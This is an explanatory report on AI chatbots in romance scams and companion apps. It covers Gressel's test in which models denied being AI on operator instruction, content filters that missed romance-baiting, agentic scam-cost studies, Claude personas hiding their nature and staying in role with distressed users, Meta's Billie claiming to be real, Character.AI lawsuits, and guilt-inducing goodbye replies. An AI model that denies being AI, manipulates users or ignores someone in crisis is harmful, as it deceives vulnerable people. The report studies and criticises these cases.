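AI disclosure means telling users that they are talking to a machine, whether at the start, at intervals or when they ask. Gressel and colleagues tested disclosure when users ask. They gave their persona's instructions to three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each, in separate sessions. Some questions were only about whether it was a bot or an AI, while others included statements that deceiving people was unethical or that the user felt uncomfortable. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

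The operator had told the models to hide that they were AI, and they did so even when a user sincerely wanted to know. Because users can't see those instructions, a chatbot's denial that it is an AI is almost worthless as evidence, at least with models like these. The test used one set of instructions and one version of each model, so it doesn't show how newer models behave or how often chatbots claim to be human when nobody has told them to.

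Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could give a partner a task that people consistently do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Such tests go out of date as models improve. They also offer little protection against romance-baiting, because many of those sending the messages are still human and would pass. Someone who is unsure about an online partner would do better to worry about requests for money than about whether the partner is a machine.

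### Why filters missed friendly messages

A content filter is a separate program that checks messages for prohibited material. Gressel and colleagues tested three that developers can add to a chatbot: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. For ethical reasons, they used a model to generate 250 romance-baiting conversations rather than send real victims' conversations to outside companies. Each generated conversation covered seven days of contact and trust-building, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them. For comparison, the researchers also generated tax scams, e-commerce scams and ordinary chats.

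The researchers ran each filter on every message and counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged at least one message in it.

| Type of conversation (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

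Gressel and colleagues report a detection rate of zero for all three filters. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations, but the researchers checked the flagged messages and found that every one was a false alarm. In one, the scammer said he was rooting for the other person's awkwardness, and the filter classed this as harassment. Such a flag doesn't detect the scam, because the filter would be just as likely to flag an innocent couple teasing each other.

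Long conversations also give a filter more chances to make a mistake. Each romance-baiting conversation had between 210 and 350 messages. At that length, one false alarm in about 1,300 messages would flag nearly a fifth of the conversations, so the 18.8% is not evidence that the filter had partly learned to recognise romance-baiting.

The three failures don't all have the same cause. OpenAI and Google designed their filters mainly to catch toxic or harmful language, and neither filter caught a single tax or e-commerce scam. Their failure on romance-baiting shows only that they are the wrong tools for finding fraud. Llama Guard 3's failure is more informative, because it caught almost every tax scam and about three quarters of the e-commerce scams but none of the romance-baiting. Tax scams contain threats and urgent demands, while the early weeks of a romance-baiting scam consist of people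 asking each other about their day.

A reminder to eat lunch reads the same whether it comes from a spouse or a scammer. A filter that treated warmth as suspicious would flag millions of harmless conversations, including those of people who use companion apps knowingly. The evidence of a scam is in how the conversation develops, for instance when rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments, so Gressel and colleagues recommend checking whole conversations. Even this might not be enough for a company that supplies the model, because if a human takes over before anyone mentions money, the part the company can see may contain no fraud.

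The conversations were generated, and real ones might contain clumsier messages that are easier to catch. The companies can also look beyond message text to signals such as how an account behaves, as OpenAI did when it banned groups of scammers. Gressel and colleagues told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the weaknesses in August 2025, and have kept the chatbot's code private to make misuse harder.

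### What a fully automated scam would cost

In 2024 and 2025, insiders said scams were not more automated mainly because trafficked workers cost less than access to a model. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) examined whether this was still true in December 2026. They tested whether AI agents, models that can carry out tasks such as browsing and sending email, could run a romance scam on their own in a simulated online world.

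The most capable models available, called frontier models, resisted, and very small models weren't capable enough. Mid-sized open-weight models complied and were capable enough. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Francis and colleagues estimate that such models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

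EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) describes how researchers ran 19 models ten times each in a setting that connected a simulated dating site, social network and email service. A run succeeded if the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details. Only 21 of the 190 runs (11%) succeeded, all of them with open-weight models. Successful runs cost about $0.20 on average, compared with about $0.30 across all runs.

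A low success rate doesn't matter much at these prices. If $0.30 is the average for all 190 runs, the whole experiment cost about $57 in model use, or less than $3 per successful run. A criminal would also stop using the models that never work.

The bigger problem is that the researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply. This let them observe the whole process, but they measured only whether an agent would complete the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone. Real targets ignore messages, ask awkward questions and tell their families. A real romance scam is also much longer. Jean Booth's lasted 237 days and included more than 10,000 messages. A chatbot's software resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so the cost of a long chat can grow much faster than its length unless the software shortens the transcript.

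The figures of $0.20 and $0.30 also exclude the cost of replacing accounts that platforms ban and of laundering money. EconoTimes reports that the researchers want to test longer conversations, less cooperative targets, account bans and mixed teams of people and AI. Until then, the 90% is best read as an estimate for the conversation work in a fairly easy case. But even if the true cost were several times higher, the old argument that trafficked labour is cheaper would look weak.

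The resistance of frontier models is encouraging but limited. Francis and colleagues used the same setup for every model and did not try to get round the models' safeguards, as a determined criminal would. They also asked the agents to carry out the scam through to the bank transfer, whereas the chatbot in the trust experiment only had to befriend someone and recommend an app. A model that refuses to ask a stranger for money may still spend weeks befriending them, which is most of the labour in such a scam.

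*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) studies whether AI models could run a delivery-fee scam on an online marketplace. It cites work by Badhe showing that an AI agent could get past refusals and conduct entire scam calls.

The concern about open-weight models has more support. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much practical help models give people who want to commit fraud. It found that 88.5% of responses offered little that a fraudster could act on. Between 5% and 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. A company can improve safeguards or ban users when a model runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

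Some people are using chatbots this way on real people, which simulations can't show. Anthropic has disclosed a network of fake dating apps. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that more than 4,700 AI personas in the network interacted with 25,000 people.

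## A network of dating apps filled with AI personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how a studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, under brands including Romi, Luma, Kira and GraceChat, and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and most of its customers were in the United States. Anthropic's figures for personas and users cover only two weeks in April 2026, so they don't show the operation's full size.

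### How the apps worked

Users swiped through a feed of profiles. About three in four were personas run by Claude. The rest belonged to real people, gig workers the studio had recruited by invitation, and users had no way to tell the two apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users who ran out could buy coins in the app to refill it.

The system prompt instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, which gave users a reason to return even when nobody was writing to them. It also showed users recorded clips if none of the gig workers was free to appear on camera, and kept a record of users who seemed to doubt that their matches were human.

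The gig workers did what Claude could not, mainly live video calls and following users back on social media. The studio paid them for each call, follow and message. They hardly had to write anything, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and they tapped one. The chosen reply replaced any automatic reply from Claude. This implies that Claude could also answer for workers who were slow or away, so the human quarter of the feed was probably partly automated too.

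Mixing in a few real people makes it much harder for users to test an app. If someone asks ten random matches for a live call, and every gig worker agrees while every AI persona makes an excuse, the chance that at least one match appears on camera is about 94%. The user then has good evidence that one person is real, but may wrongly take it as evidence about the app as a whole. Even seeing a real person on camera proved little here, because the studio was paying that person to appear.

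### Where the money came from

Claude's personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, an average of about 500 per persona, or 36 a day. There were at least 25,000 users, so each received an average of at most about 94 messages, or fewer than seven a day. Many users probably talked to several personas, so a typical conversation would have been even shorter. By comparison, Jean Booth and her scammer exchanged about 44 messages a day for nearly eight months.

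These numbers suggest that the studio made its money from many small purchases. Anthropic describes no fake investments, emergencies or bank transfers. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents for each message from a persona, the studio would have taken in $236,000 in two weeks, or less than $10 per user. A romance-baiting operation could make as much from one or two victims with average losses. A small group of the studio's users may have paid far more than the rest, but Anthropic gives no breakdown.

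In romance-baiting, criminals spend weeks talking to a victim and make their money at the end, whereas a metered app charges for the conversation itself. The studio therefore didn't need skilled staff to take over and press for a large payment, because the app collected money automatically whenever someone wanted to keep talking. Each message had to cost the studio less than users paid for it, which is much easier with software than with a person typing. The studio also had no reason to want its users to meet anyone, since users who meet someone stop buying coins.

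Small charges can add up to a serious loss. ICIJ investigated AmoLatina, a dating site that belongs to the Malta-based Social Discovery Group. Members bought credits at 40 to 80 cents each. A chat cost one credit a minute, or $24 to $48 an hour, and an email cost ten credits. Maria, a 51-year-old divorced mother in Cyprus, spent nearly two years writing to "Dan", who called her his soulmate and always had a reason not to make a live video call. By her account, she spent $61,141 on Dan and two other men, enough for about 7,600 to 15,300 emails.

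The site required members who, like Dan, used it for free to spend at least eight hours a week online and to answer 60% of chats within ten minutes. ICIJ also found evidence of paid models and of "chat operators" who wrote on their behalf. The company denies employing either and says every profile must belong to the real person who uses it. Maria's case shows how a pay-per-message site can harm someone who believes in the relationship, but ICIJ doesn't report that a language model wrote to her, so her case can't show what happened on the studio's apps. At her lowest point, her psychiatrist feared that she might kill herself. She says she contacted the site's support team and "nothing protective happened".

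Elisabeth Carter, a criminologist at Kingston University, told ICIJ that when a site calls itself safe and verified, "you park your own human intuition and defer to the site". That trust is especially misplaced when the company running the app also runs the fake profiles. Such apps complicate the usual advice to be wary of a match who wants to move to a private messaging app. On a service that charges by the message, a match who is affectionate for months but will never meet or talk anywhere else is also a warning sign.

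### Why the deception didn't show in the conversations

Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The system prompt resembled instructions for ordinary role play or a companion app, where people who receive the same affectionate messages know they are talking to a machine. The advertising and the sale of coins made the messages deceptive here, and neither was visible in any exchange. The content filters in the trust experiment had a similar problem with the friendly early weeks of a romance-baiting scam.

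No single AI company could see the whole business either. The studio used one company's model to suggest replies to gig workers and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. It also bought much of its access to models through resellers, which spread its activity over many accounts. Anthropic had the studio's developer documentation as well as its chats, which probably helped to reveal what the chats were for. A supplier that saw only the chats would have had much less evidence of their purpose.

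Anthropic's explanation is mostly convincing, but the prompt did contain a clue: the studio had told the personas never to disclose that they were automated. This doesn't prove fraud, because a legitimate companion app might give the same instruction to preserve the illusion for users who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Still, a model that disclosed it was automated whenever a user sincerely asked would have protected some of these people, even with no information about the coins. It would sometimes interrupt a role play that the user was enjoying, but that seems a minor drawback.

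The failure with distressed users is harder to excuse. In a small number of the sampled exchanges, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude continued in persona. Recognizing that someone in acute distress may need help from a real person doesn't require knowing how an app makes money. Anthropic doesn't quote the replies, and some may have been kind or sensible. But users who confided in a match believed that someone was worried about them, and may have felt less need to tell a person who would actually worry.

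Safeguards therefore have to cover both whole customer accounts and single conversations. Account checks can look for signs of a deceptive business, such as thousands of dating personas under one operator. Whatever the business is, a person in crisis can still be identified by checking the conversation itself. In this case, the conversation checks should have worked even while the account checks were failing.

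### What Anthropic did, and what its account leaves out

Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the operation, including those of the studio's employees. It shared its findings with the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and with Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. A ban cuts off access to a model but doesn't shut down an app, and it may not last. In an unrelated case in the same publication, an operator Anthropic had banned regained access within days.

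Anthropic doesn't say whether Apple or Google removed the apps, or whether anyone told the users that most of their matches were machines. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case, notes that Anthropic also didn't report financial losses or the users' ages or sexes, name the studio, or say whether anyone had gone to the police. Anthropic's account includes no testimony from users, so readers can't tell how many felt attached to a persona, how many recognized it as AI, or how many enjoyed the conversation and would have paid for it anyway.

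All of this comes from Anthropic, whose model the studio misused. The company has an interest in showing that it catches abuse and in presenting this abuse as hard to spot. Its message counts are probably reliable, since the messages passed through its own model, but it chose which exchanges to sample and doesn't say how many it sampled. Its admission that Claude continued when users were distressed is more credible than most company statements because it reflects badly on Anthropic.

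KSL reported the case alongside FBI figures showing that losses to romance scams rose 38% in a year to nearly $1 billion, with Americans over 60 losing more than half of that. These figures cover romance scams in general and probably include very little from apps like these, because someone who paid for conversation and received it may never find out that there was anything to report.

### Ashley Madison and other fake matches

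Dating companies were creating fake profiles of women long before they had language models. Staff at Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, created what regulators called "engager profiles" to get men to pay. MediaPost's *Ashley Madison Settles With FTC Over Hack* reports more than 28,400 of them in 2014, about six times the number of personas Anthropic counted. The scale of the fakery in 2026 was therefore not new.

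The engager profiles only had to get a man to pay to reply, because only paying members could use all the site's features, such as sending messages and chatting in real time (FTC, 2016). According to MediaPost, the profiles persuaded 19 million Americans to pay. The FTC made a weaker claim, that the operators lured customers, including 19 million Americans, with profiles designed to make them pay. A language model can keep answering after the first payment, which makes it practical to charge for the conversation itself.

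Hackers stole Ashley Madison's records in July 2015 and published the details of more than 36 million users the following month. According to Consumerist's *Ashley Madison’s Penalty For Exposing Details On 36 Million Users?* (2016), it then became clear that some of the women were "fembots". In both cases users had suspicions, but the fraud became public because someone obtained internal records: hackers in 2015 and a model supplier in 2026.

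Some of Ashley Madison's customers probably kept quiet out of shame. Fortune (2016) cites reports that people who disputed charges were told the company would mail records of their activity to their homes, where a spouse might open them. One of them had demanded a refund because he discovered that the women messaging him were bots.

The operators settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia in December 2016. The FTC had accused them of misleading members about who was writing to them and of failing to protect their data. The judgment was for $8.75 million, but the operators had to pay only about $1.6 million in total, less than nine cents for each of the 19 million Americans. Existing consumer law could clearly deal with the deception, but such a small payment is a weak deterrent.

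Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a closer parallel to the studio's network, a Telegram bot that sold AI help to romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several models and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning one with high emotional intelligence. It also offered images for fake profiles and replies for different stages of a scam, aimed at targets in the United States, Japan and Korea.

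Those 10,000 users were customers of the service, not victims, so the figure isn't comparable with the 25,000 people on the dating apps. The more important difference is that a scammer using the Telegram bot still had to find a target, ask the bot for a reply and send it, while Claude wrote directly to users on most of the studio's profiles. The studio's gig workers had much the same kind of help as the scammers.

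Neither case shows how people come to sign up, but *Fauxmantic Overtures* does. In this March 2026 report, Graphika, a company that studies online manipulation, found social media accounts that used AI-generated pictures and short videos to advertise attractive singles who did not exist. Many targeted older people or those looking for a wealthy partner, and one Facebook asset had 342,000 followers. The links led to 26 niche dating sites that did little more than send anyone who tried to register to one of ten sites connected to a company called SuccessfulMatch.com.

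Some of the 26 sites probably belonged to outside marketers who earned a commission on sign-ups, so the company may not have controlled all the advertising. Graphika calls the whole arrangement a scam, but its evidence is mostly about the advertisements and the links between the sites. It doesn't establish whether people or chatbots answered users after they joined.

People can also lose their privacy on such sites. SuccessfulMatch.com runs a dating site for people with sexually transmitted infections, and members accused the company of passing their HIV and infection status to other dating sites. Graphika reports that a court awarded plaintiffs $15 million in 2014 over a leak of medical information to more than 1,000 similar sites. Someone who later discovers that a match was fake can't take back what they disclosed when they joined.

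## Personas that said they were real: Meta's Big sis Billie and Character.AI

The studio behind the dating apps was misusing another company's model. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Character.AI, a companion app, ran their own chatbots on their own services, with no criminal intermediary. Some of their personas claimed, or allegedly claimed, to be human. Three users have died, and their families blame the chatbots.

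### Thongbue Wongbandue and Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke at 68, had recently got lost walking near his home, and was about to be tested for dementia. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes how he came to believe that a young woman in New York was waiting for him. His family gave Reuters transcripts of his chats with Big sis Billie.

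The woman was Big sis Billie, a chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger. Meta had launched the original Billie with Kendall Jenner's likeness, alongside other characters with celebrities' faces. It later dropped the faces but kept a version of Billie with a stylised picture of a dark-haired woman. According to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*, Billie introduced herself as "your older sister and confidante" at the start of every chat. Nobody knows how Bue first came across her.

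The chat soon turned flirtatious. Bue's messages were often garbled, and he wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. When he suggested slowing down because they had never met, the chatbot offered to come to New Jersey to meet him. He said he would visit instead. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. Dupré quotes one answer in *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot*: "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" The chatbot also gave him an address and a door code.

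Bue packed a suitcase in March 2025, and his wife and daughter couldn't talk him out of going. He fell while hurrying through the dark to catch a train. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) dates the fall to 25 March and his death to 28 March.

The transcripts are strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and they explain why Bue left home. The chatbot's part in his death is less direct, since a man in poor health could have fallen on any trip, but he had no other known reason to make this one. Meta declined to comment on his death or on why it let chatbots claim to be real people. It said that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", but nothing suggests that Bue mistook the chatbot for a celebrity.

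### What Meta's rules allowed

Meta's staff and contractors worked from a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what its chatbots were allowed to write. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real or proposing to meet users in person.

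Meta was stricter about some other falsehoods. Its chatbots could invent a story that a living British royal had a disease, but only if they acknowledged that it was untrue. An AI label like the one on Billie's chats is a poor substitute for that acknowledgement if the chatbot then contradicts it, though Meta could argue that the label served the same purpose.

The gap may have been an oversight, since the document set out minimum standards rather than ideal behaviour. But current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on keeping users engaged. Two people said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

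Billie may have claimed to be human without being told to by Meta. When someone asks a flirtatious young woman whether she is real, "yes" is the reply that best fits the conversation. The transcripts don't include the system prompt, so we can't tell from them whether the claim was an instruction or a side effect of the persona. Either way, Meta controlled the persona and could have tested how it answered when users asked whether it was real.

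### Why the label failed

Meta did label Billie as AI. A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts seem to have pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under her name. But her profile picture had a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark authentic accounts, and the chat took place in an app people use to talk to friends and relatives.

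A larger label would have helped a little, but the main problem was that the chatbot contradicted it. To believe the label, two small letters shown to every user, Bue would have had to disbelieve a persona he had come to trust, which answered him personally whenever he had doubts. His daughter Julie said that telling him what he wanted to hear was fine, "but why did it have to lie?" She thought an honest answer would probably have deterred him.

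*Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025) includes two views on how to fix this. Livia Garofalo, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, wanted frequent and firm reminders that the partner is not real. Robert Mahari, of Stanford's Codex Center, was more sceptical. He argued that disclaimers change little for most companion users, who already know they are talking to a machine, and that companies can't easily stop a persona from contradicting a disclaimer.

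Mahari is probably right about most users, but Bue didn't know whether Billie was real, and he asked repeatedly. Someone with memory lapses might forget one honest answer, but an honest chatbot would have told him again each time he asked.

Jean Booth's case shows that honesty is not enough for everyone, so it makes sense to restrict what a persona can do as well. A companion chatbot has no good reason to give out a street address as its own or invite a user to visit. A rule against this would have protected Bue without anyone having to recognize that he was vulnerable. His messages also showed that he was vulnerable, and a check on the conversation could have detected this, as with the distressed users of the dating apps.

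### A response mostly about children

Reuters published the story of Bue's death and its findings about Meta's rules on 14 August 2025. Meta had already removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* reports that Meta had not published its revised rules.

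Meta also began training its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert help and to avoid certain topics with them, including self-harm and romance. PC Gamer's *Meta implements new rules for its AI after disturbing child safety report* adds that Meta temporarily limited teenagers to a small selection of characters. Billie's Instagram account went offline, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*.

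Politicians also concentrated on children. On 15 August, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) announced a Senate investigation into whether Meta's products exploited or deceived children. Four days later, a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) began with the risks to children and also raised transparency and misinformation. The Office of Senator Markey urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. After a hearing in September, Hawley demanded documents from Meta, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

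The rules on children deserved this attention, but a ban on romantic chat with teenagers would not have protected a 76-year-old. Age limits also do little for people who become vulnerable as adults, as can happen after a stroke at 68. Mahari worried that policymakers would rely on age limits and leave adults with few safeguards, though some state laws do require chatbots to tell adults that they are not human.

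### How Character.AI's characters work

Character.AI lets users create characters by entering a name, a description and a definition of how the character should behave. They can keep a character private or share it. They can also write a persona for themselves, which affects how characters reply. Most of a character's behavior still depends on the company's own model.

Much of this description comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit against the company that runs Character.AI. At that stage the court had to treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so the ruling doesn't prove them. It describes a free app with a $9.99 monthly subscription for faster replies and exclusive content. Until August 2024, the app's rating allowed 12-year-olds to use it.

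Responsibility is harder to assign here than with Billie, because a stranger may have written the character. But the company built the model and the interface. Dots appeared while a character was "typing", and characters wrote hesitations such as "Uhm", which made them seem more human. The plaintiff also alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. The company told Reuters that it prominently informs users that characters are not real people, which could be true even if the characters claimed otherwise, as Billie did.

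### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, brought the lawsuit. The ruling quotes his chats with characters from *Game of Thrones*. One character asked him to stay faithful to it and take no interest in other women, and another took part in sexualised role play with him.

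In his last messages he wrote about coming home to a character, and the character encouraged him. Neither mentioned suicide, so a filter looking for the word would have missed the exchange. But Garcia alleged that characters had made remarks about suicide in other chats. Someone who had read the whole history would have had good reason to worry.

The chats cannot show whether Garcia's other claims are true. She alleged that her son became addicted within a few months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and that the app caused his death. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the character. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was the cause.

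Garcia also alleged that her son believed the characters were real. This is hard to judge, because he used invented names in the chats, as people do in role play, and may have understood at least some of the time that the characters were fictional. If so, a clearer label might not have helped him much, any more than it would have helped ELIZA's users.

Suicide rarely has a single cause. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Google, which Garcia also sued, denied any role in her son's death. Character Technologies fought the case mainly on legal grounds, and the ruling doesn't record the company proposing another cause. At a trial, it could have pointed to his diagnosis and argued that an illness had come first and led him to the app. Even if that were true, Garcia could have replied that an app for teenagers has to be safe for those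 who are already unwell.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents, who sued in September 2025, allege that she told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that the app neither directed her to help nor alerted anyone. If this is true, the failure is harder to excuse than missing an ambiguous phrase, because she had described the danger explicitly.

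Character.AI told The Independent in October 2024 that it had added safety measures over the previous six months, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they mention self-harm or suicide. The company introduced this basic crisis protocol after both children had died.

### What the court decided

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, for which a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid case. She did not decide what caused Setzer's death.

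Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, covers what its chatbots write. The company compared the case to earlier suits over suicides blamed on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons, Courthouse News reports. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words put together by a language model should count as speech.

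Conway drew on an opinion by Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies remove posts. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm can carry out a person's decision to exclude a message, and so express that person's choice. If a company lets a language model decide what is hateful, it is less clear that any human has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case.

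FIRE, an American free speech group, calls Conway's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, highlights the words "at this stage". Conway left the question open, so headlines claiming that chatbots have no free speech protection would go too far. The company's comparison with songs and games has some force, since many people use its characters to write fiction. But unlike a song, a chatbot can respond to a particular teenager and ask him to stay faithful to it.

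Conway gave a firmer answer on product liability, the law that makes companies responsible for defective products. Character.AI argued that its app was a service. Conway held that it was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia could therefore sue over the app's design, including its lack of age checks and of a way to block indecent content. Conway cited a Florida case in which a court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product, after a claim that it had distracted a driver.

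Conway's distinction between design and expression works well for age checks but less well for human mannerisms, which she also counted as design. A chatbot's "uhm" is both a design choice and an expression. So is its claim to be human, because the claim consists of words but a company can train its model not to make it. If courts treat the claim as speech, it will be harder to sue companies over it. Conway did let Garcia sue over it under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices.

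She also allowed claims against Google, whose technology and cloud services Garcia said the app had depended on. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Garcia's son rather than at Garcia.

Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that in January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to young users, including two suicides. Settling spared the families a trial, but no jury weighed the evidence on what caused the deaths. Other judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling, but families suing other companies, including OpenAI, can cite it.

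### Characters that claimed to be therapists

One character Setzer talked to presented itself as a licensed cognitive behavioural therapist. Garcia alleged that supposed mental health professionals were among the characters the app recommended most often. But she never specifically alleged that her son believed these characters were licensed, and Conway relied on the app's other humanlike features when she let the deception claim proceed.

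The Pennsylvania Department of State avoided that difficulty when it asked a court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine without a licence, in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed in May. State law doesn't require the department to show that anyone suffered harm, which makes the case easier to prove than a wrongful death claim. But it still has to persuade a court that a chatbot can practise medicine and that the company is responsible when it does.

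A chatbot's false claim to be a licensed therapist is more dangerous than most invented details because it gives people a reason to rely on the advice. A licensed therapist has training and can lose the right to practise, neither of which is true of a chatbot character. ELIZA could imitate a therapist, and modern models do so far more convincingly. Someone who thinks the chatbot is a therapist may also put off finding a real one.

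A notice that the character is fictional has the same weakness as Billie's label, because the character's description contradicts it. Ben Winters, of the Consumer Federation of America, told Hendrix that the law should strictly prohibit chatbots from acting as licensed professionals. Companies could enforce at least part of such a rule by searching character descriptions for claims of a licence. The rule needn't stop researchers from testing chatbots as treatment, since a chatbot can offer therapy exercises without claiming to be a therapist.

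### Limits on minors, then bankruptcy

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The change took full effect in late November. This is a much stronger safeguard than a label or a pop-up, because it works even if a child doesn't believe a notice or type the word that triggers a warning. But the company has to know who is under 18, and the restriction doesn't apply to adults.

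New allegations followed in October 2026, when Kentucky's attorney general claimed in a filing that some Character.AI chatbots had encouraged users to harm or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the conversations date from 2025 and that some allegedly involved children. If the conversations are genuine, the measures the company described in 2024 were not enough. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour, and the company has since added further safeguards. But a reporter's short test could easily miss a failure that is rare or appears only in long conversations.

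Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the platform will close if no suitable buyer comes forward. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* names Disney as the buyer of those assets. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reports that the bankruptcy court approved bidding rules on 4 November.

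Forty attorneys general have asked for consumer protections in any sale of Character.AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the limits on minors as voluntary and incomplete, and warns that a new owner could reverse them. The attorneys general are also concerned about the data the company holds, including private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. Garcia (2025) objected in her Senate testimony that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

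Closing the platform would remove the risk of a careless new owner, but it could hurt people who depend on their characters. The company's bankruptcy announcement included a link to support resources.

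## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Many companion apps earn more when people stay, so a company's interests can conflict with those of a user who wants to stop, whether for the evening or for good. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They found that popular apps often replied with a guilt-inducing message or a teaser, and that such replies kept people talking.

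### How often people say goodbye

Most users leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the wellbeing app Flourish, and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment. The paper's claim that nearly a quarter of users say goodbye fits only the Cleverbot conversations. The share across all three sets is about 13%.

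More than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye. This may be partly because a longer conversation has more chances to contain one of the 60 expressions, but people who have talked for an hour may also feel they should say goodbye to the chatbot. A typed goodbye is useful to a company because the software can reply before the user closes the window.

### What six apps replied

De Freitas and colleagues then had GPT-4o play a user and say goodbye 200 times on each of six apps. The farewells were therefore simulated, although the paper's abstract calls them real. Each time, the simulated user exchanged four pairs of messages with a character before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

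They counted 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. They found none on Flourish, the sixth app.

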